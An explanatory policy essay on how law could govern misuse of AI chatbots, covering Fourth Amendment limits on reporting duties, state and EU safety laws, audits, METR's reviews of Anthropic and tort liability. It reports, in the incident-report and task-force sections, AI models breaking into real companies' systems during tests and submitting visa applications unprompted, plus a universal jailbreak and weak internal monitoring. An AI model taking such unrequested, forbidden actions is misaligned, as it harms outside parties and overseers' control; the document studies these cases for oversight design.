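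NCMEC is a private nonprofit, but in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, wrote that it was a government entity or agent. Congress funded it, required companies to cooperate with it, and authorized it to open material that would otherwise be illegal to possess. So Congress can't avoid the Fourth Amendment by having companies send reports about AI users to a nonprofit instead of the FBI.

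Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company has reported. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that an officer needed one to open an email attachment that Google's software had matched to a known abuse image but no employee had viewed. Three other appeals courts had allowed officers to open such files without a warrant, relying largely on how accurate the matching is. A user's consent to scanning doesn't settle the question. ZwillGen (2026), a law firm, reports that the Fourth Circuit has held that accepting a provider's terms of service does not remove Fourth Amendment protection against the government.

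A classifier that flags conversations about explosives is much less accurate than image matching, so even a court that trusts image matching might object if police read a conversation that nobody at the company had read. Human review would make a developer's reports more accurate and easier to use in court.

### Why bank law is a poor model for conversations

Banks must monitor their customers, and courts have allowed this for half a century. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act. According to *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), it mattered that the government needed legal process to obtain the records banks kept, and that the rules covered particular kinds of transactions and had a clear connection to law enforcement. Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the Court went further and held that customers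 have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records because they voluntarily share the information with the bank.

This "third-party doctrine" would leave chatbot users almost unprotected, since they share every word with the developer. But the Court has been limiting it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a decision it called narrow, the Court held that investigators conducted a search when they obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone locations from his carriers without a warrant. It reasoned that location records reveal a great deal about a person's life, and that people don't really choose to share them, because they need phones and phones create the records automatically.

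The newest ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), is broader. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police got a "geofence" warrant requiring Google to provide data on every phone within 150 meters around the time of the robbery. They narrowed the list in stages to three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that this was not a search, because Chatrie had turned on Google's location history himself and police had looked at only a short period.

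On June 29, 2026, the Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Justice Samuel Alito dissented. The majority left the lower courts to decide whether the warrant itself was valid, the law firm Paul, Weiss notes.

*Chatrie* is about locations, but the Court compared location history to emails, documents and photographs, which a user reasonably considers his own even when Google stores them. A chat log is much more like those than like a bank statement. When de Mello Barreto applied *Carpenter* to chatbots in 2025, he thought the weakest point in the case for protecting conversations was that people type them on purpose. *Chatrie* makes that much less of a weakness. Lower courts could still read *Chatrie* narrowly,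 as many did with *Carpenter*, but the government could no longer rely on *Miller* to defend a law that made developers watch conversations the way banks watch payments.

### When the state asks for the chats

Police can also demand Ray's conversations from the developer. The Stored Communications Act would require them to get a warrant, but the ruling in the Tumbler Ridge cases left it unclear whether the Act covers chatbots.

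Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, makes a good case that the statute applies to conversations with hosted AI models. She writes that for more than 20 years, courts have readily treated what people send to a website as electronic communications, even though a computer receives it. A federal agent who sought ChatGPT records in 2025 also relied on the statute, though she admits he may have copied the wording from an older application. Before *Chatrie*, a ruling that the statute doesn't apply could have left conversations with little protection beyond company policy. Now the Fourth Amendment may well require a warrant anyway. Company policies also vary. Unlike OpenAI's, xAI's mentions "a subpoena, court order, or warrant" without specifying which one it requires for conversations.

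The 2025 warrant was unusual because the agent did not know whose account he wanted. He was investigating child exploitation, and a suspect had told an undercover investigator about unrelated conversations with ChatGPT, including one in which the suspect asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), the warrant identified the account by that prompt and ChatGPT's reply, and ordered OpenAI to provide the user's name and other details.

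That request was about one person, and the prompt was unusual enough to identify him. A request would be much broader if police investigating a poisoning asked for the name of everyone who had asked a chatbot about the poison in the past month. If one user in 100,000 had done so, the request would cover 12,000 people on a chatbot with 1.2 billion users, mostly students, crime writers and worried parents. OpenAI's policy requires demands to "unambiguously identify" the accounts, which should exclude such a request, but a court might order the company to comply. The digital rights group EFF reports that the Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that the Fourth Amendment categorically prohibits geofence warrants. Other courts have disagreed, and *Chatrie* did not settle whether police can use a warrant to search through everyone's records for a suspect.

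Pfefferkorn thinks companies should resist early. Once Google began complying with geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. An AI company could similarly change how it stores old conversations so that it couldn't hand them over, unless the law required it to keep them.

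### Three duties Congress could impose

De Mello Barreto, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, examines how such laws could apply to AI. He focuses on catastrophic misuse, mainly biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, so his proposal would not cover an invoice fraud like Ray's. His analysis suggests three possible duties, which Congress could combine.

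| The developer must | What this would catch | Legal risk | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what it finds | Misuse it already detects | Low, if it is free not to search | Some companies look less, others report too much |
| Keep records | Evidence about suspects police already have | Moderate, and probably higher since *Chatrie* | More private conversations for litigants and thieves to obtain |
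| Monitor its users | Misuse at companies that now barely look | High, because the company may count as a government agent | More false reports and more reading of innocent people's chats |

A duty to report would be most useful when a banned user moves to another company. If one developer bans somebody who keeps asking how to make a nerve agent and reports it to a central office, that office could warn the others. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have given developers 72 hours to report AI safety incidents to the state attorney general, but the governor vetoed it. The incident-reporting laws that states have passed since then mostly cover dangerous events, not suspicious users.

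But like a duty to warn, a duty to report only what a company finds gives it a reason to find less. De Mello Barreto notes that Meta reports abuse images from public Facebook feeds but can't see them in encrypted WhatsApp messages. AI companies could similarly limit what they see by running models on users' devices or using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Congress could prohibit companies from deliberately avoiding evidence of misuse. The proposed Cooper Davis Act, which would make online services report certain drug crimes, includes such a ban. But a company under that ban is no longer clearly "free to choose not to search", and the government won *Rosenow* because of that freedom.

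Other companies would report too much, because fines push them toward reporting just as lawsuits do. If a report cost $100 to prepare and each missed dangerous user brought an $850,000 fine, a developer would save money by reporting anyone with more than about a one in 8,500 chance of being dangerous. Section 2258A avoids the worst of this over-reporting by punishing only companies that knowingly fail to report. If a developer forwarded every flag from the sensitive classifier in the earlier example, it would send about 62 million reports a year, nearly all of them about harmless people. That is 13 times the number of suspicious activity reports that all American financial institutions file.

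Keeping records would help in a case like Ray's, where the police start with the bank account and reach the developer weeks later, though it would not find anyone new. It would also prevent users from deleting what they have said. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, points out that people other than the police can obtain stored conversations. In December 2025, a federal court ordered OpenAI to give opposing lawyers in a copyright case 20 million ChatGPT conversations, mostly from people with no connection to the lawsuit. Hackers would value the same records. A short retention period for flagged accounts would provide much of the benefit with far less exposure.

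A duty to monitor would reach companies that now do very little, which the other two duties can't. It is also the most likely to fail in court. Congress could try to rely on *Skinner*, where the Court upheld the railroads' tests because they prevented accidents. That argument is more plausible for a narrow scan for biological weapons than for a general search for crime, and it gets weaker if the main purpose is to give prosecutors evidence. Congress could reduce the legal risk by requiring models to refuse dangerous requests without requiring companies to report the users who make them. That would block the dangerous answer but leave the user free to try elsewhere.

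### The civil-liberties objection

A law that sent some chatbot conversations to the government could silence people with violent thoughts, but it might also stop users with nothing criminal in mind from telling chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and political doubts. Once the system existed, officials would be tempted to use it for other purposes.

The Bank Secrecy Act shows how a reporting duty can grow without anyone voting to expand it. In 1972, the Treasury set the threshold for cash reports at $10,000, which was a very large payment then but is now an ordinary price for a used car. GAO calculates that the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept up with inflation, and that using the adjusted figure would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports each year since 2014.

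De Mello Barreto responds to the objection by proposing several safeguards. Automated systems would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, and companies could not send the government unflagged conversations. Companies would delete the data after a set time unless a warrant required them to keep it, and police could not use it to pursue other crimes. Independent boards would check whether the system was spreading beyond its purpose, and users could sue if somebody improperly accessed or shared their data. He argues that such clear rules could protect privacy better than the present arrangement, where companies interpret vague exceptions for themselves and may give officials more than they have to.

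He may be right about users of companies that already monitor closely and share readily, but users of companies that do no monitoring would be worse off. The limit on using the data for other crimes would also be hard to keep. If a reviewer checking for biological weapons came across child sexual abuse material, section 2258A would require a report. The limit would therefore need an exception from the start, and lawmakers would soon hear requests for more.

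A more practical problem with the right to sue is that people can't sue over a report they never hear about. Bank customers aren't told about reports on them now. An AI law could require the government to notify reported users once an investigation ends without charges, and let a judge delay the notice if it would endanger somebody. This would also let the public know how many harmless people the system had reported.

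## How outsiders check what developers do

Reporting laws give the state information about a developer's users but very little about the developer. After Ray's conviction, outsiders would still not know whether the company had run the fraud checks it advertised. To check on a company, outsiders can read its published safety framework, receive its incident reports, audit it, or test its models before release. Legislators and officials designed most of these methods with catastrophes in mind, so the methods deal with a user who wants a nerve agent far better than with one who forges invoices.

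### Published safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's public account of which dangers it tests for, which results would concern it, and how it would respond. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds for dangers such as help with new biological weapons. A threshold is a level of model ability at which the company has promised to take stronger precautions.

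California has required large developers to publish such frameworks since January 2026, under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The requirement covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, take in more than $500 million a year. These companies must follow the framework they publish and explain any important change within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

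Both laws leave the content of the framework largely to the company. This gives developers a reason to promise less, since a developer complies by respecting a weak threshold but breaks the law by missing a strict one. The company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that automates AI research among the changes since its previous report. Anthropic decided on these changes itself, though the new thresholds may well be better, since the old ones were partly guesswork.

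Outsiders can also check a developer's judgment about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, checked one such judgment by Anthropic using a private version of the company's report and other confidential data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An attorney general who read only the public version would have been unlikely to reach that view.

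The fines are small too. In the earlier worked example, a company saved $9.5 million a year by choosing basic monitoring over strong monitoring. A $1 million fine wouldn't change its choice, even if the attorney general caught it every year.

SB 53 covers only the most extreme misuse. Its frameworks deal with "catastrophic risk", which means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so the definition would exclude an attack in which a hacker closely directs the model. It would also exclude fraud in almost any realistic case, since losses from all the separate AI-related scams the FBI counted for 2025 added up to less than $1 billion.

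### Incident reports

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority that can act, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires authorities to publish individual reports, but California's office will publish anonymized yearly summaries from 2027.

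The definition of an incident matters more than the short deadlines. If the Tumbler Ridge shooting had happened in California, SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report it. The shooting killed or wounded 35 people, while the threshold is more than 50, and nobody had stolen a model or lost control of one.

A deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't cover incidents that a company fails to discover. Anthropic had this problem in the summer of 2026, after its models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That scan left out a set of transcripts in which the model had also had internet access, and Anthropic noticed them in August only because it was assembling material to share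 with METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

No user had asked for these break-ins, so they were not misuse. But the case shows that an outside reviewer can be useful before reading anything, because preparing the files made the company look in a place it had overlooked. It also shows how thoroughly a company must search before it can confidently report no further incidents. If it had stopped after its first scan, it would have missed an incident without breaking any reporting deadline.

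Outsiders can also learn about problems from employees. According to *New York Times* reporting cited by Duball, OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach, and the company ignored them. SB 53 protects employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk, so at least some of these warnings could now reach someone outside the company. An employee who thought the company was missing too much invoice fraud would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

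### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models offered in Europe, wherever their developers are based. Developers must keep technical documentation for these models, with some exceptions for open-weight models. Developers of the most capable models, those that pose "systemic risk", must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

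These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, many times the amount needed to change the choice in the worked example.

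The EU also covers somewhat more misuse. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code covers a hacker who closely directs a model, a case that California's definition misses, but Ray's letter would still be too small to count.

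The Act places duties on some deployers as well as on developers, and there is a theoretical argument for regulating both. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* describes a mathematical model in which a developer and a deployer each choose how much to invest in safety. If a regulator sets a weak minimum for the deployer alone, the developer may cut its investment by more than the deployer adds, making the product less safe than it would be with no rule. Suitable minimums for both can make each willing to invest, because each knows that the other must. The model does not test any actual law. The American state laws regulate only the developer, so they avoid the failure the model describes, but they also place no duties on the company behind a letter-writing app that Ray might use.

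### What an audit of misuse controls would involve

Frameworks and incident reports depend on what the company chooses to disclose, while an auditor can also examine what it does not. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. California and New York have no such requirement.

The most useful figure an auditor could supply about misuse is how much of it the developer's classifiers miss. One way to estimate this is to read a random sample of the accounts that the classifiers did not flag. If one in 10,000 of those accounts is used for fraud, an auditor who checked 30,000 would expect to find three fraudulent accounts and would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. A small team could check that many in a few months.

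Sampling is impractical for finding the rarest misuse. In the earlier example, the sensitive classifier missed 12 people planning violence among 1.2 billion users. An auditor would have to check about 265 million accounts to have a 95% chance of finding even one of them.

The alternative is to plant test cases. The auditor writes, say, 200 conversations in which someone gradually reveals a plan for an attack, and runs them through the service without telling the staff who review flags. If the system catches 180, its true detection rate for such conversations is probably between 85% and 93%. Nobody has to read a real user's chats. But the auditor has to imagine what a real planner would write, and someone whom the classifiers already miss may write quite differently.

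Some evidence suggests that regular tests of this kind would help. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, highlights Anthropic's disclosure of an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks. Anthropic revised its past assessment of the risk after discovering the gap. An auditor who planted a few test conversations every month might have found it in the first month, although that depends on where the gap was. None of the laws described so far would clearly have required Anthropic to report the gap, since no one seems to have been hurt.

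### What METR could and could not establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best public record of what an outside evaluator can achieve at a frontier developer. They deal with harmful behavior by the models themselves and with AI that automates research, so they don't show how well Anthropic catches fraudsters. An evaluator auditing misuse would face much the same difficulties as METR did.

An evaluator can find errors in a company's reasoning even when it agrees with the conclusion. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low but found that the report's evidence did not show this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. The sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR reached its own conclusion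 largely from other evidence, including its own tests.

The October review examined the possibility that a model would act against its developer in a high-stakes setting. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

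Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less on the company's safeguards or training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that METR's own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

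That last finding is a strong argument for outside review, because a reader of the public report would have formed too favorable an impression. But reviewers who see only a company's own report can't tell what it leaves out. They can say that an argument is weak or that an example supports the opposite conclusion, yet they have to trust that the company included the worst examples it had.

Anthropic has since allowed much more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that, from October 15, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, workspace and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Anthropic also gave up its veto over publication of METR's risk analysis.

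Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. METR therefore learned much more from its better access, but the public mostly has to trust METR's account.

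Keeping audit results confidential may be the best available way to protect competitive secrets, but there is less reason to keep results about misuse confidential. Publishing exactly which requests get past a classifier would help criminals. However, a developer could report, for example, that its classifier caught 90% of the fraud attempts and 60% of the attempts to plan violence that an auditor planted as tests, which would tell rivals very little.

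### Whether auditors are independent

Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which promised this access, compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the accounting profession would generally see a conflict of interest if auditors had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

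The most serious concern is METR's lack of authority. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor after a bad report, but Anthropic invited METR and could withdraw the invitation. The concern that METR is too close to Anthropic is fair, though METR has repeatedly published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, once when Anthropic could have vetoed them. Outsiders can't know whether a more distant evaluator would have been harsher.

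A strict independence rule would also exclude many qualified auditors, because few people know how to evaluate a frontier model and many of them have worked at a developer or with people who do. Accounting has had the same problem, and since 2002 American law has dealt with it by regulating the auditors. A public board inspects firms that audit listed companies, and the partner in charge of an audit must rotate off after five years. AI auditing has no such board, so a developer that dislikes one auditor's methods can hire another, which gives auditors who want the work a reason to avoid methods that developers dislike.

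A state could fix the worst problems with audits that companies commission at little expense. A regulator could choose the auditor from an approved list and receive the full report directly, including anything the company redacts from the version others see. The company could still pay for the audit, but it would no longer choose the auditor.

### Government testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024. In 2025, Anthropic let CAISI and its British counterpart attack early versions of its classifiers. The testers found a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works for many different requests, and Anthropic rebuilt part of its safeguards in response. But no law lets CAISI demand a model or stop its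 release.

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a 30-day review in which national security agencies could examine the AI models most capable of hacking before their release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the review is voluntary and that the government gained no authority to approve or block a release. By August, officials had drafted a framework for the tests and invited the companies to discuss it, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). At that point, the White House had published nothing on how companies would submit models or what would happen after a bad result.

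The government was much more forceful in other cases. Also in June, it required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, citing national security and cybersecurity. Fast Company Middle East reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew both models from everyone. SiliconANGLE describes the measure as export controls and identifies one of the models as Fable, the public version of Mythos. Officials feared that foreign adversaries would use Fable to attack American companies and infrastructure. The White House also told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

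| Federal measure | Legal basis | Whether it can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | Voluntary agreements | No |
| The 30-day review and the August framework | The president's authority over federal agencies, which does not bind companies | No |
| Restriction on two Anthropic models | Export controls, most likely under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | In effect, yes |
| Instruction to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 | Apparently informal | Only if OpenAI goes along with it |

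The export-control law lets the Commerce Department restrict transfers of sensitive technology to foreigners, even those inside the United States. This makes it powerful against a chatbot with users worldwide, but Congress wrote it to control who gets a technology, not to make the technology safe. It is also badly suited to stopping misuse, because the restriction on Fable covered foreign hackers but not American ones. Soon afterwards, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3, with weights that anyone could download, as Fast Company Middle East notes.

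No federal law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, but a company that saw what happened to Anthropic in June has good reason to find out whether officials object before it launches one that is good at hacking. An informal system like this lacks the published criteria, deadline and right of appeal that a formal licensing system would have. The company can't be sure what officials will accept, and officials who are angry about something else, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic, have another way to put pressure on it.

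Testing before release also has a more basic limit, which is that officials can find out whether a model will explain how to attack a power station, but not who will ask it to. Ray's request would pass any sensible test, because a model should be able to write a letter about a change of bank details.

### Whether the government has enough people

The tests are becoming too easy to find the limits of new models. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Mythos 5 before its release in June, it ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on what the model could do. That would have required harder tasks, which take skilled people a long time to write. METR instead relied on background knowledge and a little extra information from Anthropic to judge that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend.

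Government testers face the same problem with less money than the companies they test. In 2024, Congress provided up to $10 million to set up CAISI's predecessor. That would employ 33 people for a year at $300,000 each, well below what leading developers pay experienced researchers, and leave almost nothing for computing. Those 33 people would have to cover several developers, each releasing several models a year.

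Even a well-funded regulator may struggle to hire and keep experts, because some of the best-qualified people already work for the companies, and those who join the government can soon leave for much higher pay. A regulator can rely on outside evaluators for part of the work, as the EU's law allows, but it still needs enough experts of its own to recognize a poor evaluation. Otherwise it will approve whatever the evaluators and companies agree on.

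These limits are a reason to give the government narrow tasks it can do well. A handful of people could plant test conversations on every large chatbot each month and publish the results side by side. They would not need access to company secrets, and they would catch the kind of gap that Anthropic overlooked for eleven months. Judging whether an entire frontier model is safe would take far more people, and METR's experience suggests they would still be unsure.

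### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord to arrange outside checks on themselves. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Duball calls the accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", after the president's preferred term for AI.

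The two-page document contains four commitments. Each company will have internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. An internal team will check that these controls work, an external auditor or evaluator will check them again, and an independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems. The listed risks do not include fraud or planning for ordinary violence, so a company could keep all four commitments and do nothing about Ray.

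The accord has no penalties and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". It may have slightly more legal force than that, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which could include a company that advertised an audit it never had. But this would enforce a safety promise only indirectly, and only if the commission chose to bring the case.

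The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, now helps lead the task force that Trump set up to follow through on the accord, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Force.

The task force's first action concerned a model's own behavior. An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, and in response the task force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any "rogue behavior", according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification, but no obvious statute lets them punish it. The planned reporting system, which Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is to build, could be more relevant to misuse. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work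 with a 120-day clock*, lists jailbreaks, breaches and hacks among the things it should cover. Users who want a model's help with a crime often start with a jailbreak, so reports of new ones could let every developer block a method that had worked on another developer's model.

The White House's AI task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and model control and accountability. The members did not discuss new laws or rules. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Ofcom would call this co-regulation only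 if a public authority could step in when the organization failed.

The accord originally had no dates, but on December 3 the six companies agreed on deadlines with the task force, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have in place minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

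A company can easily hire an auditor in four weeks if it decides what the auditor will look at. The companies have set no date for the audits to finish. The task force's 120 days end around February 12. By then the new auditors may have been at work for only six weeks, so the officials will probably have to decide what the government should do before they have seen any completed audits.

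## Making developers pay for harm, or shielding them

If an auditor found that Ray's developer had run careless fraud checks, the contractor would still be out $40,000 and would have to sue the developer to recover it. Liability assigns responsibility after the event, when a court decides whether somebody other than the victim must bear the loss. In the United States, courts mostly decide this under tort law, the law of wrongful injuries, which state judges have built up case by case.

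### Three ways to sue

Suppose a classifier flagged Ray on his third evening, when he asked for the same letter in five lawyers' names, and nobody at the developer read the flag. The contractor's lawyer could claim negligence, strict liability or a product defect against the developer.

A party is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and so harms someone to whom it owed that care. One common test of reasonable care compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose reviewing a flagged account costs $50, and one flagged account in 200 belongs to a fraudster who would otherwise steal $40,000. Each review then prevents an average of $200 in losses, so leaving flags unread looks careless. If only one flag in 2,000 is right, a review prevents an average of $20 in losses, and skipping it looks sensible. The contractor's case could therefore depend on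 what share of the developer's flags are false. Developers don't publish that figure, but a court could order this one to reveal it.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so the contractor wouldn't need those figures. Courts apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that courts are unlikely to extend it to AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Legislatures could extend it instead. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, would treat frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity. But it covers only catastrophic harm, so it wouldn't help the contractor.

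A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI defends strict liability by arguing that it only makes developers pay for harm they cause. That is a good argument when a model breaks into a computer by itself, but in a misuse case, the two sides disagree about whether the developer caused the harm.

A product-defect claim says that a product was unreasonably dangerous because of how the company made it, designed it or failed to warn about it. Lawyers often call this strict liability too, but a design claim usually depends on whether a safer design was practical, which is close to asking whether the company was careless. It is also unclear whether a chatbot is a product, and the Future of Life Institute says in another model bill that courts have applied product law to software inconsistently. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product claim go ahead against Character Technologies,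 whose chatbot a 14-year-old had used heavily before he killed himself. But an early ruling by one trial judge doesn't bind other courts. A defect might also be hard to show in Ray's case, because his chatbot worked well and wrote a clear business letter.

The contractor faces a further problem because he lost only money. American courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to someone who had no contract with the defendant. They are much readier to award them for physical injury, so the Tumbler Ridge families don't have this difficulty. A new European Union directive makes it easier from December 2026 to win compensation for harm from defective software, but it doesn't cover purely financial losses either.

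### Why the crime gets in the way

The developer's lawyers would argue that Ray's choice to steal, rather than an unread flag, caused the loss. They would call the crime a superseding cause, an independent act that breaks the link between the defendant's carelessness and the harm.

This defense doesn't always work. A hotel that hands out room keys without checking names can't blame everything on the burglar, because the check is meant to prevent theft. Similarly, a developer that runs a fraud classifier can hardly claim it never expected a customer to commit fraud.

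But the contractor would have to show that the developer owed him a duty, which is difficult for the reasons raised in the Tumbler Ridge suits. He would also have to show that he would have been saved if someone had read the flag, which is hard because Ray could have finished the letter on a competitor's chatbot. A developer's lawyers could even cite rival companies' weak controls as a defense.

The claim is stronger when the model itself produces what injures someone. Four people are suing xAI, alleging that its chatbot Grok generated sexualized images of them without their consent, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Like the contractor, they are victims of other people's requests, but here the image is itself the harm and no further step is needed. xAI wants to move the case from California to Texas.

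### Splitting the bill

If Ray used a deployer's letter-writing app, a jury could divide the blame among four parties. Suppose it assigns 70% to Ray, 15% to the deployer, 5% to the developer, and 10% to the contractor, who never phoned to check the new bank details.

In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the app company owes $6,000 and the developer $2,000. Ray owes $28,000 but has spent the money, so the contractor recovers only $8,000. In a state with joint and several liability, the contractor can collect $36,000, everything except his own share, from either company, which must then seek the others' shares from them. California keeps this rule for financial losses but not for pain and suffering.

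Joint liability helps victims, but it makes the richest defendant the best one to sue. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the policy researcher Dean Ball, gives the example of Manus, an agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Ball expects that if a business using Manus harmed someone, the victim would sue Anthropic, however small its part in the harm. The Future of Life Institute has the opposite worry, that developers use contracts to shift their liability to deployers. According to its summary of the strict-liability bill, the bill would void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's losses.

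A victim can choose whom to sue regardless of what the companies have agreed between themselves, but their contract may determine which of them ends up paying. A small deployer that signed a developer's standard terms could end up responsible for a model it can't inspect.

### Where American courts stand

No American court appears to have made a developer pay for a crime a customer committed with its model. The suits that could change this are at an early stage, and some may fail for reasons that have little to do with negligence. For example, developers may argue that Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from suits over what their users post, also covers what a model writes.

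State governments are suing as well. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for allegedly misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). That request was still pending in mid-November. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties, paid to the states, and limits on self-improving models.

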